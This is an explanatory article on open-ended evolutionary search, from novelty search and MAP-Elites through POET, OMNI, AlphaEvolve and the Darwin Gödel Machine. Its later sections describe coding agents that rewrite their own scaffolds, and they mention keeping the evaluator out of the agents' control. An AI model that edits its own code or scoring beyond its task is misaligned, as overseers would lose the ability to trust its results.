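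*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious and distant a goal is, the less a measure of closeness to it helps in choosing which direction to search.

This explanation fits searches with a fitness function better than it fits the digital worlds. Tierra and Echo had no stated objective, and they stalled anyway. Competition may have acted like an objective, though. When every creature in Tierra got the same processor time, shorter programs won, and programs kept getting shorter until evolution got stuck. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) cites biologists such as Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, who doubt that selection drives complexity upwards. On this view, strong selection removes anything that departs from the best behaviour found so far, including whatever might have led to the next innovation. Lehman and Stanley describe the view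 as growing but controversial.

The EQU experiment in Avida supports part of this view, because EQU evolved only in populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions. However, those simpler functions were objectives too. Objectives can work well if somebody already knows the stepping stones.

### Deception

Lehman and Stanley use a Chinese finger trap to illustrate deception, in which following the objective leads away from it. The trap is a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube, so the solution starts with pushing them together, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective won't reach it in a reasonable time.

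By that definition, we could call any failed search deceived, which wouldn't explain why it failed. In their main experiment, the cause is easy to see. A simulated robot has to find its way through a maze to a goal, and the fitness function rewards it for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line. Some passages lead towards the goal but are dead ends.

A robot that heads straight for the goal gets stuck in a dead end, but it scores high because it ends up close to the goal, perhaps just one wall away. The real route starts by leading away from the goal. A mutant that gets halfway along this route finishes further from the goal than the stuck robot, so it scores lower and is less likely to have offspring, and so the population fills up with robots in the dead end.

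A better fitness function, one that measured distance along the passages instead of through the walls, would remove the trap, but only someone with a map of the maze could write it. Nobody has such a map for an unsolved problem. Lehman and Stanley make a similar point about training a system on a series of gradually harder tasks, which requires the experimenter to know the subject intimately and works badly if the right series is unknown.

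### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards robots for doing something new. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter decides how to describe behaviour. In the maze, the description is the position where the robot finishes.
2. The computer tests each new robot and compares its behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive, which holds past behaviours that were very unusual when they first appeared.
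3. The robot's novelty score is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours.
4. Robots with high scores reproduce. If a score is above a set threshold, that behaviour also joins the archive.

As a formula, the novelty of a behaviour $x$ is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest behaviours. The maze experiment used the square of the ordinary distance. Suppose $k$ is 2 and earlier robots finished at (1,1), (2,1) and (1,3). A new robot that finishes at (2,2) has squared distances of 2, 1 and 2 from them. The two smallest are 1 and 2, so its novelty is 1.5. Another robot finishes at (6,4), with squared distances of 34, 25 and 26, so its novelty is 25.5. The second robot is far more likely to reproduce, even if the first one stopped right beside the goal.

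The archive keeps the search from repeating itself. Without it, a corner that robots had explored and abandoned would count as new again. The archive doesn't always have to keep every entry, though. When Lehman and Stanley limited it to the 250 most recent, all 40 runs still solved their hard maze.

Rewarding novelty leads to more than random wandering, because the easy ways of being different soon run out. Once robots have finished in all the places they can reach by driving straight, only a robot that can steer around a wall will finish somewhere new. The robots' neural networks also start small and gain neurons and connections over time, so the search tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

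Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with ordinary fitness-based search and with a control that chose parents at random. Each run in the two enclosed mazes tested up to 250,000 robots.

| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

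In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. The learning method was the same in both cases and only the reward rule differed, so the failure came from the objective. In the medium maze, rewarding closeness found the goal every time but needed about three times as many tests as novelty search.

The last row shows the main weakness of novelty search. With two outer walls gone, a robot could leave the maze and stop somewhere new in the empty space outside without getting any better at navigating mazes. Novelty search therefore relied on the walls to make new behaviour useful. Fitness-based search did no better there, so switching to it would not have helped.

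Novelty search had a smaller advantage in a second task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search, which rewarded distance. The best walker covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with fitness-based search. Early on, novelty search rewarded robots for falling over in new ways, which gave it a path to walking that rewarding distance did not.

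Novelty search fails more often in harder mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports 100 runs per method in an extremely deceptive maze. Objective search never solved it, and novelty search solved it 48 times. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that departs from predictions based on recent trends, solved it 67 times.

Novelty search creates no pressure to improve a solution once it has found one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest using an objective for the final refinement. They do not present novelty search as a replacement for objectives.

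### Keeping the best of every kind

Quality-diversity methods combine the two ideas, because solutions compete on performance but only with others of the same kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the grid-based version, MAP-Elites. The experimenter chooses a measure of performance and a few descriptors, which are features that can differ between solutions. The computer divides each descriptor into ranges, and every combination of ranges forms one cell of the archive.

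Suppose we are designing a fast robot, and our descriptors are height (short or tall) and weight (light or heavy). This gives four cells. Two random designs start the archive: a short, light robot that moves at 2 km/h and a tall, heavy one that moves at 4 km/h. At each step, the computer picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of the robot in it, and tests the copy. With invented speeds, three steps might go like this:

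| Step | Parent | Altered copy | What happens to the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, light, 2 km/h | Tall, light, 1 km/h | It enters the archive because its cell is empty. |
| 2 | Tall, heavy, 4 km/h | Tall, heavy, 3 km/h | The computer discards it because the robot in its cell is faster. |
| 3 | Tall, light, 1 km/h | Tall, light, 6 km/h | It replaces its parent. |

The robot from step 1 was the slowest of all, so a search that kept only the fastest designs would have dropped it. But it became the parent of the fastest robot. Its own parent came from a different cell. The archive also helps because a good design for one purpose can be a useful starting point for another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than separate searches for each cell did.

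Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used this kind of archive to help a real six-legged robot recover from damage. Their descriptors were the shares of time each leg spent on the ground. With five possible values for each of six legs, the archive had $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. They simulated millions of gaits on an undamaged robot and filled about 13,000 cells, each with the fastest gait found of that type.

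When the real robot was damaged, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured its actual speed, and adjusted its predictions for that gait and similar ones. It repeated this with the next most promising gait until one gait's measured speed exceeded 90% of the best speed it predicted for any gait in the archive.

The researchers tested four kinds of damage, including one missing leg and two missing legs. Recovery typically took about a minute and eight attempts. The robot then walked at 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, depending on the damage, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard hand-designed gait. Without the archive, the same trial-and-error method had to search all 36 settings that control a gait, and it found no working gait.

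This is strong evidence that variety has practical value. A search for the single fastest gait would have returned one that probably relied on all six legs. But MAP-Elites still applies an objective, in this case speed, within each cell. It also has to stall eventually if the grid is fixed, because once every reachable cell is full, the search can improve existing solutions but cannot find new kinds.

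### Inventing problems along with solutions

A fixed maze limits what novelty search can discover, just as a fixed grid limits MAP-Elites. Letting the problems evolve too can avoid this limit. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, Brant and Stanley's minimal criterion coevolution, which evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of maze solvers. A solver can reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce if at least one solver can solve it. Both populations grew more complex and varied in a single run, without an archive or a description of behaviour.

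However, minimal criterion coevolution does not select for solvers that get better at a maze they have already solved. It also rejects any maze that no solver can solve yet, even if one could learn to solve it with a little training.

POET, the method that Wang and his co-authors developed, addresses both problems. It keeps a collection of obstacle courses and pairs each one with an agent, a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. A run starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats three activities:

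- **Creating courses.** The computer alters courses whose agents have learned to do well, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump. It accepts a new course only if an existing agent gets a middling score on it, which suggests that the course is neither trivial nor hopeless. It favours courses that differ most from earlier ones.
- **Training.** Each agent practises on its own course.
- **Transfer.** The computer regularly tries agents on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

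One run shows why transfer matters. An agent on flat ground had learned to move on its knees, and because this worked, training put little pressure on it to change. A copy of the agent was then trained on a new course with small stumps. Kneeling made the copy stumble there, and over several hundred rounds it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the standing agent back to the flat course, where further practice raised its score to 349. The kneeling agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training, and it never learned to stand when the researchers let it train alone for 3,000 rounds.

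About half of these attempts to replace an agent succeeded. Without transfer, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

Ordinary training from scratch failed on three courses that POET had invented. A score of 230 counted as success, but the best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on a rough course and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still, because they lost 100 points for falling over. This is deception again, since an agent has to risk falling before it can learn to jump.

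A gradual training programme did better. The researchers started an agent on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards one of POET's courses, using as much computation as POET had needed. This often worked for the easiest category of courses but not for the two harder ones.

The comparison favours POET in one respect, because Wang and colleagues chose the test courses from those that POET had already solved. They did not test whether POET could solve a difficult course chosen in advance, and they acknowledge that it cannot guarantee reaching any particular target. The experiment therefore shows that open-ended search can solve problems that direct training cannot, but not that it is the better way to solve a problem we choose.

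### Enhanced POET

The first version of POET described each course with a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width. This limited both the courses it could build and the differences it could detect between them. Enhanced POET, the 2020 version, eased both limits.

It generates the ground with small neural networks that can grow during the run, and in principle they can produce a landscape of any shape. To decide whether a course is new, it looks at how the course ranks the agents. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, finish first, second and third on flat ground. The computer turns the ranks into the numbers 0.5, 0 and −0.5. C walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps. On a course with high stumps the order is reversed, giving −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The distance between the two courses is

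$$\sqrt{(0.5-(-0.5))^2 + (0-0)^2 + (-0.5-0.5)^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

A third course might look completely different from the flat one, but if the agents rank in the same order on both, the distance between the two courses is zero. Before ranking, the actual method treats all very low scores as equal, and all very high scores as equal, so that differences among very weak agents or among very strong ones do not count. This measure needs no list of features and could work for problems unrelated to walking.

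Wang and colleagues also introduced a measure of progress that counts the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every agent so far, and that some agent eventually solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds. Its growth slowed slightly after 30,000 rounds, which the researchers attributed to harder courses taking longer to learn. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

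The new terrain probably made most of the difference. When the researchers used the new measure of novelty with the old terrain, the courses were about as varied and difficult as before, but producing them took 82% more computation. Removing the fixed objective had not been enough to keep the original system from stalling. The researchers attribute its plateau to the fact that it could build only a few types of obstacle and gradually ran out of new combinations, which agrees with Taylor's argument that a world needs a rich medium.

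Abandoning a fixed objective may not be enough in Enhanced POET either. Its designers expect the count of new obstacle courses created and solved to flatten eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many kinds of course. They attribute this limit to the simple world and consider the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". Confirming that would require a world that can keep supplying new challenges.

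### Who decides what counts as different

In most of these methods, a person chooses how to describe behaviour, and the search cannot reward differences that the description leaves out. Critics can therefore say that the experimenter has only replaced one fixed target with another. In the maze, for example, finishing position was a convenient description because the task was to reach a location.

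Several experiments suggest that the exact choice of description often matters less than one might expect. Lehman and Stanley tried a much cruder description, which divided the hard maze into 16 squares and recorded only the square where the robot stopped. Novelty search still reached the goal, but took about three times as long. A far more detailed description, with 400 numbers tracing the robot's whole path, hardly changed the results. Cully and colleagues replaced their six descriptors with six drawn at random from a list of 63, and the damaged robot still recovered.

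However, a bad description can make novelty search less effective. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so the search treated them as identical and missed some of the stepping stones.

All of these descriptions were also about movement, so none would have captured a robot learning to signal to other robots or to build something. Enhanced POET comes closest to avoiding this limit, because it measures novelty by how agents perform and not by features that somebody listed. But people still designed the walker, its physics and the rule for scoring it. More recent searches have the same limit. For example, the search that Michel and colleagues used on Flow-Lenia could look for variety only in what it measured.

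### Novelty without interest

A second objection is that most new things are not worth having. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, point out that the standard definition of creativity requires a product to be valuable as well as novel, whereas novelty search tests only for novelty. Lehman and Stanley concede that in a maze it could forever evolve new networks that stop in slightly different places, without producing anything impressive. Hughes and colleagues require learnability as well as novelty for a similar reason.

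A minimum test for reproduction, like the one POET applies to new courses, excludes tasks that are impossible or far too easy, but not boring ones. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of a household robot that could spend forever learning to arrange cutlery in slightly different ways, each new and learnable. They argue that attempts to define interestingness with a formula have always failed, because a search finds ways to score well without producing anything interesting.

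OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing should reflect some of those judgements. OMNI gives the model a list of tasks that an agent can already do and prompts it to predict which others would be interesting to learn next. It combines the answers with a measure of learning progress, which favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. If the model labels a task boring, the agent becomes a thousand times less likely to practise it.

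The main test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. They added 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete.

| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
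| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement | 82 | 14 |

An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time. The model's judgement helped agents learn more tasks in total, even though most of the tasks were boring, probably because an agent that has mastered the basic skills can easily repeat them. The model's judgement worked almost as well as correct labels supplied by the researchers.

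But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and most people would have agreed at a glance. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise obvious repetition, which is useful, but not that it can recognise a promising stepping stone.

### Letting the model invent the tasks

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) went further by using language models to write the tasks. One model reads a selection of earlier tasks, including some that agents failed to learn, and proposes a new one in plain English. A model then turns the proposal into code for the simulated world, the reward and a test for success. A check compares the new task with the most similar earlier tasks and rejects it if it isn't interesting enough. If the task passes, an agent tries to learn it, starting from the skills of an agent that mastered a similar task.

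In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, so the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross it. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, the system proposed platform tasks without pushing. It adjusted the difficulty without anyone writing a rule for doing so.

In a longer run of 200 rounds, it produced tasks as different as kicking a ball at a moving target, delivering objects and crossing rough ground. The researchers trained no agents in this run because they assumed every task was solvable. The tasks covered a wider range than in runs without the archive or without the judgement of interestingness.

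Faldor and colleagues also adapted Enhanced POET's progress count to include only tasks that were interesting as well as solvable. The count kept rising for as long as they could run the system, which they call "a new high watermark" for the field. But the run they describe in most detail had only 16 successes, 6 failures and one task that the system rejected as uninteresting. Enhanced POET ran for 60,000 rounds, and its predecessor took 20,000 to level off, so a couple of dozen tasks are far too few to rule out a plateau.

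The count also relies on a language model to determine what is interesting, as does the system it measures. If the model classifies superficial variety as real novelty, the system will produce superficial variety and the count will go up. The test for success was imperfect too; in a study with 50 participants, people agreed with it 72.7% of the time.

More fundamentally, if Stanley and Lehman are right that nobody can recognise a stepping stone in advance, a model that has learned from human writing probably can't do so reliably either. It may reject an odd idea because nobody has yet found a use for it. Faldor and colleagues think that a growing archive of discoveries could help the model judge ideas beyond what people have written about, but they leave this for future research.

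## The view that random mutation was the weak part

OMNI-EPIC uses language models to invent problems, while other systems use them to write the mutations. A random edit nearly always breaks a program, but a model trained on human code has learned which changes tend to make sense. If random mutations were too crude to build anything complicated, informed changes should let evolution go further.

Programs are particularly hard to improve by random mutation. A small change to a neural network's weights usually changes its behaviour a little, but changing one symbol in a program can stop it from running at all, which is why Ray gave Tierra a more tolerant language. In genetic programming, which breeds programs to solve problems, researchers often have to choose beforehand which functions and variables evolution can use. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) points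 out that this limits what can evolve, whereas a human programmer can import a library or write a new subroutine.

Changes that only work together are the hardest for random mutation to find. Suppose a random edit has one chance in a thousand of making the right change at one place in a program. If five places have to change at once, the chance of getting them all right is $(1/1000)^5 = 10^{-15}$. A programmer routinely makes all five changes together when renaming a variable that appears in five places.

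Random mutation can still build complicated things if the intermediate stages are useful, as it did with the logic function EQU in Avida, but it needs millions of attempts.

### The first language-model mutations

Lehman and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, used a "diff model" trained on changes that programmers had saved on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with a short message describing it. Given a program and a message, the model wrote a change to the program that fit the message. It had 300 million parameters, tiny by today's standards.

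The first test of the diff model used a short program that adds four binary digits and reports whether the sum is odd. The program contained up to five bugs, and a single mutation had to fix them all. The first four were misnamed variables and the fifth was a wrong number. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 random mutations fixed all five. The diff model could fix all five, and its success rate dropped only when the fifth bug, which was of a different type, was added. The test suits the model because programmers often make and correct such mistakes.

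The main experiment used Sodarace, a simulation in which two-dimensional robots made of weights and springs are scored on how far they travel. Each individual was a Python program that built a robot, and the model's training data contained no such programs. MAP-Elites kept the best robot for each combination of height, width and mass in an archive of 1,728 cells, with each measurement divided into 12 ranges. Each run started from one barely working robot and tested 1,024,000 altered programs. Most starting designs led to a nearly full archive. Further training on edits that had been accepted into the archive made the model's mutations much better, whereas random copying errors cannot be improved this way.

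Lehman and colleagues put much of the blame for the stall on the environment, and did not expect better mutations to end it by themselves. They wrote that the best systems of the time showed only "weak open-endedness", which ends in a plateau once the possibilities run out. They proposed worlds in which agents leave behind inventions that make further inventions worthwhile, as doors gave people a reason to invent keys, and keys a reason to invent lock picks. In Tierra, for example, informed mutations would probably have produced faster copying sooner, since the rules rewarded little else.

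### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, made the approach well known. In AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores the result. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate the cycle with a program that trains a neural network to recognise images:

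1. The computer draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with others that serve as inspiration. In the example, the parent's network gets 86.2% of images right and an earlier program's gets 79.6%.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and an instruction to suggest an improvement. Users can add equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which gives the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. Here it enlarges the network and switches to a training method that also keeps the weights small.
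4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It starts with quick, easy tests and goes on to harder ones only if the program does well.
5. A promising program joins the database with its score, and later cycles can use it as a parent.

The storage rule determines which programs the search can build on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct, highly ranked programs return to the database. The ranking depends on features such as length and complexity as well as the score, so the database doesn't fill up with near-copies of the current leader. Both systems divide the population into "islands", groups that evolve mostly on their own. If one island gets stuck on a mediocre idea, the others can still find a better one.

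FunSearch runs the same cycle in a simpler form. Its prompt contains earlier solutions and little else, and the model writes a new version of one short function. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
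| Goals | One score | One or several scores |
| Language-model samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |

The last row bears directly on whether mutation was the weak part. In AlphaEvolve, a better model improves the results even when everything else stays the same. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, perhaps because a short function and a bare prompt gave a more capable model little to work with.

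### Results, and which of them still stand

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computer graphics and AI. The method taught in school multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices using 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels reduces the 4 × 4 case to $7 \times 7 = 49$. For 56 years, nobody improved on 49 with a method that works for ordinary numbers and extends in the same way to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48, for matrices of complex numbers. It also beat the best known methods for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes.

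AlphaEvolve evolved a standard program that searches for multiplication methods, and the evolved program found this one. Fifteen mutations changed how the program started, how it adjusted its guesses and how it pushed them towards whole or half numbers.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. In a larger study of 67 problems, AlphaEvolve made small improvements on 23, matched the best known answer on 36 and fell short on eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, said that an expert working for a few months might have obtained any one of these results, which makes AlphaEvolve's breadth more impressive than any single answer. *AI as a research partner*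 (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes using AlphaEvolve in theoretical computer science to find structures that help prove certain problems are hard to solve even approximately.

Some of the records were soon beaten. The kissing number is the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls in 11 dimensions. The mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov had beaten AI in other dimensions by looking only for highly symmetric arrangements, and he predicted in HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* that the 11-dimensional record could go well beyond 600. It stood at 604 by May 2026, after AI agents on a public platform had improved on one another's submissions.

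The Station, another multi-agent system, found new arrangements of the same size. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, describes how its agents worked on 12 problems from the AlphaEvolve catalogue and two others. They got new results on five:

- They found new exact arrangements of 604 balls for the kissing problem.
- They set a record for a discrete version of the Kakeya needle problem, which is about fitting a needle's every direction into as little space as possible.
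- They set another for the sign uncertainty problem, which comes from the mathematics of waves.
- They found an infinite family of finite-field Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction.
- They substantially raised the lower bound for Erdős's minimum-overlap problem. AlphaEvolve had worked on the other side of this problem, lowering the upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The true value lies between the two bounds.

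The Station is open-ended in a way that AlphaEvolve is not. No fixed rule picks the parents. Agents built on models from several companies choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish their results for other agents to read. They also produced theorems explaining why their constructions work. These theorems are more useful to mathematicians than a list of coordinates.

### The falling number of samples

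Generating a mutation with a language model takes far more computation than flipping a random bit, so these searches are practical only if they need few mutations. Each Sodarace run used about a million, and FunSearch used millions. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands, which made it feasible to spend up to 100 hours of computing time testing a single candidate.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, reports that its open-source system ShinkaEvolve (2025) solved complex optimisation problems with only 150 samples. ShinkaEvolve adapts its choice of what to sample as the run proceeds, and saves effort by filtering out programs that are too similar to earlier ones. It also produced a new rule for training language models made of many specialised parts. The rule spreads the work more evenly among those parts.

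These totals come from different problems and models, so they do not show that ShinkaEvolve is thousands of times as efficient as FunSearch. Much of the reduction must come from the models, since models that write better code need fewer attempts. *CodeEvolve* (2025) offers a more controlled comparison. Given the same budget, its island-based search did better than the open-source systems ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine, although it used open-weight models.

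Even 150 good mutations are few by the standards of artificial evolution. A population in the EQU experiment produced that many offspring in a small fraction of one generation.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve uses a separate system to mutate the programs it evolves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evolving programs are coding agents that produce offspring by editing their own code, so an agent that gets better at programming should also produce better mutations.

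The name *Darwin Gödel Machine* refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The first agent was a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a simple scaffold that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. The parent reads records of its performance on a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and builds it into its code. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt 200. The process changes only the scaffold, not the language model.

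Every agent that can still edit code stays in the archive, however low its score. The chance of becoming a parent rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. In a simplified version, each agent's weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{score}}{1 + \text{offspring}}$$

An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves 30% and has no offspring gets 0.3, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to reproduce next.

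Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained tools for viewing particular lines and replacing exact strings of text. They also learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a language model pick the best. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have dropped both.

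The SWE-bench gain is far too large to be luck, because chance typically moves a score on 200 tasks by only three or four percentage points. The best of 80 agents will still look somewhat better than it is. The winner scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark.

Two comparisons show which parts of the design mattered. In one, the original agent wrote every change, so mutations did not improve as the agents did. Scores rose early but soon levelled off, which is good evidence that the quality of mutations limited the search. In the other, the system kept no archive and always edited its latest working version, so one bad change held back everything that followed. This is a weak baseline, because most engineers would at least go back to the best version so far, and a comparison with that approach is missing.

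The improvements also carried over to other models and tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used in the search, the original scaffold solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot made a smaller difference on SWE-bench, raising the score from 20% to 24.5%. Current models score much higher on SWE-bench with scaffolds that people wrote, but the finding that an agent could improve its own scaffold still holds. A single run took about two weeks.

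### Later self-modifying agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Several later systems work on that part.

A coding agent that performs well does not necessarily produce descendants that perform well. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor cited in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), therefore judges an agent by how well its descendants perform instead of by its own score alone. This rewards features that do little at first but make later improvements easier.

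*CORAL* goes further and removes most of the fixed rules. Its long-running agents decide what to explore, reflect on their results and share a lasting memory. The evaluator stays separate, so the agents do not control their own scores. Researchers now also study how much of the search to hand over to agents, which *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) treats as a matter of separating powers.

In Sakana AI's Digital Red Queen (2026), a collaboration with MIT, language models write programs that fight one another in the old game Core War. Each new program has to cope with earlier ones rather than a fixed benchmark, as Tierra's hosts had to cope with parasites. Sakana AI reports that complex strategies emerged and that separate lines of programs converged on similar ones. Convergence can mean that a strategy is good, but it can also mean that the models keep producing the same ideas.

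### Whether the store of ideas runs out

The main objection to relying on language models for mutations is that their suggestions may become repetitive. The model's weights usually stay fixed during a search, so all its suggestions draw on what it learned from human work. Random mutation is wasteful, but it doesn't favour familiar ideas. A language model may suggest the obvious improvements first, then variations on them, and then very little. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studies this kind of convergence in evolving programs.

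The Darwin Gödel Machine's inventions fit the objection well. Its search rediscovered finer editing tools and the ability to choose among several attempts, both of which human engineers had already given coding agents.

AlphaEvolve's matrix result is harder to dismiss. The individual changes to its search program were also familiar to any machine-learning engineer, such as adding random noise, penalising large values and varying a setting in cycles. But nobody had combined them in that way, and the model could not have reproduced the method with 48 multiplications from any textbook.

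Known parts can therefore lead to unknown results. A model that knew only 1,000 techniques could choose 15 of them in about $7 \times 10^{32}$ ways. Almost all of these combinations would be useless, which is why the evaluator matters so much. Each test shows whether a combination works on the problem, a fact that was not in the training data. The next prompt includes that fact, so the model can build on it.

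Research without a score is a tougher test, because no evaluator selects which ideas to keep. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the Station's agents the main questions of three recent AI papers, without the answers or web access. Six agents worked on each question. A supervisor discouraged them from changing direction too soon, and they were regularly prompted to reconsider whether their work was worthwhile. On average they recovered 62.7% of the papers' findings, while two other automated research systems recovered between 14% and 21%.

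The models may have seen some of these papers in training. But the rival systems used some of the same models, so memory alone can't explain the Station's lead. The agents also studied two questions with no paper to rediscover, and these results are stronger evidence. Some of their findings closely matched work that researchers published after the models' training data ended. On one question, about how traits pass between language models through seemingly unrelated data, the agents also proposed a new explanation for why the transfer sometimes fails and a way to restore it.

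Du and Chung also found that the agents rarely recovered findings that required them to build a deeper explanation on earlier discoveries, and spent much of their effort on directions that human researchers consider unpromising. The agents seem to have lacked judgement more than ideas.

The newest mathematical results suggest that the store holds much more than the objection assumes, and that evolution may not be needed to reach it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved or made substantial progress on 372 open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt, so they did not require evolving a population of programs over thousands of cycles.

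An earlier Google DeepMind experiment measured more directly what evolution adds. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an agent that uses an evolutionary algorithm to coordinate several helpers. It solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent without the evolutionary algorithm could solve the same nine but spent more on the hardest ones, so on these problems evolution saved money without extending what the model could do.

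This supports the view that the source of mutations matters more than the procedure around it. It also makes these systems' success weaker evidence about open-ended evolution, because asking a good model directly would have achieved part of that success.

People also keep adding ideas from outside the model. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out how to state their problems and what to reward, and often discovered hidden constraints only after seeing early results. A carefully shaped evaluator therefore contains a good deal of human insight before the first mutation. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a version of the system that searches for outside knowledge itself.

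The weights can also change. Lehman and colleagues improved their diff model by training it on its own successful edits, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the scripts that train their language models. For now, the knowledge stored in the weights mostly grows when a company trains a new model. Evolutionary search already helps a little with this, because AlphaEvolve found ways to speed up the training of the Gemini models that write its mutations.

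## Do searches driven by language models still stall?

Searches driven by language models mostly still stall, at least over the run lengths that researchers have tested carefully. A typical run finds a few large improvements, then spends much of its budget on changes that lead to no further improvement. The main exceptions are searches that get exact or detailed feedback. Some runs that stop improving also haven't really stalled, because they are already close to the best possible answer.

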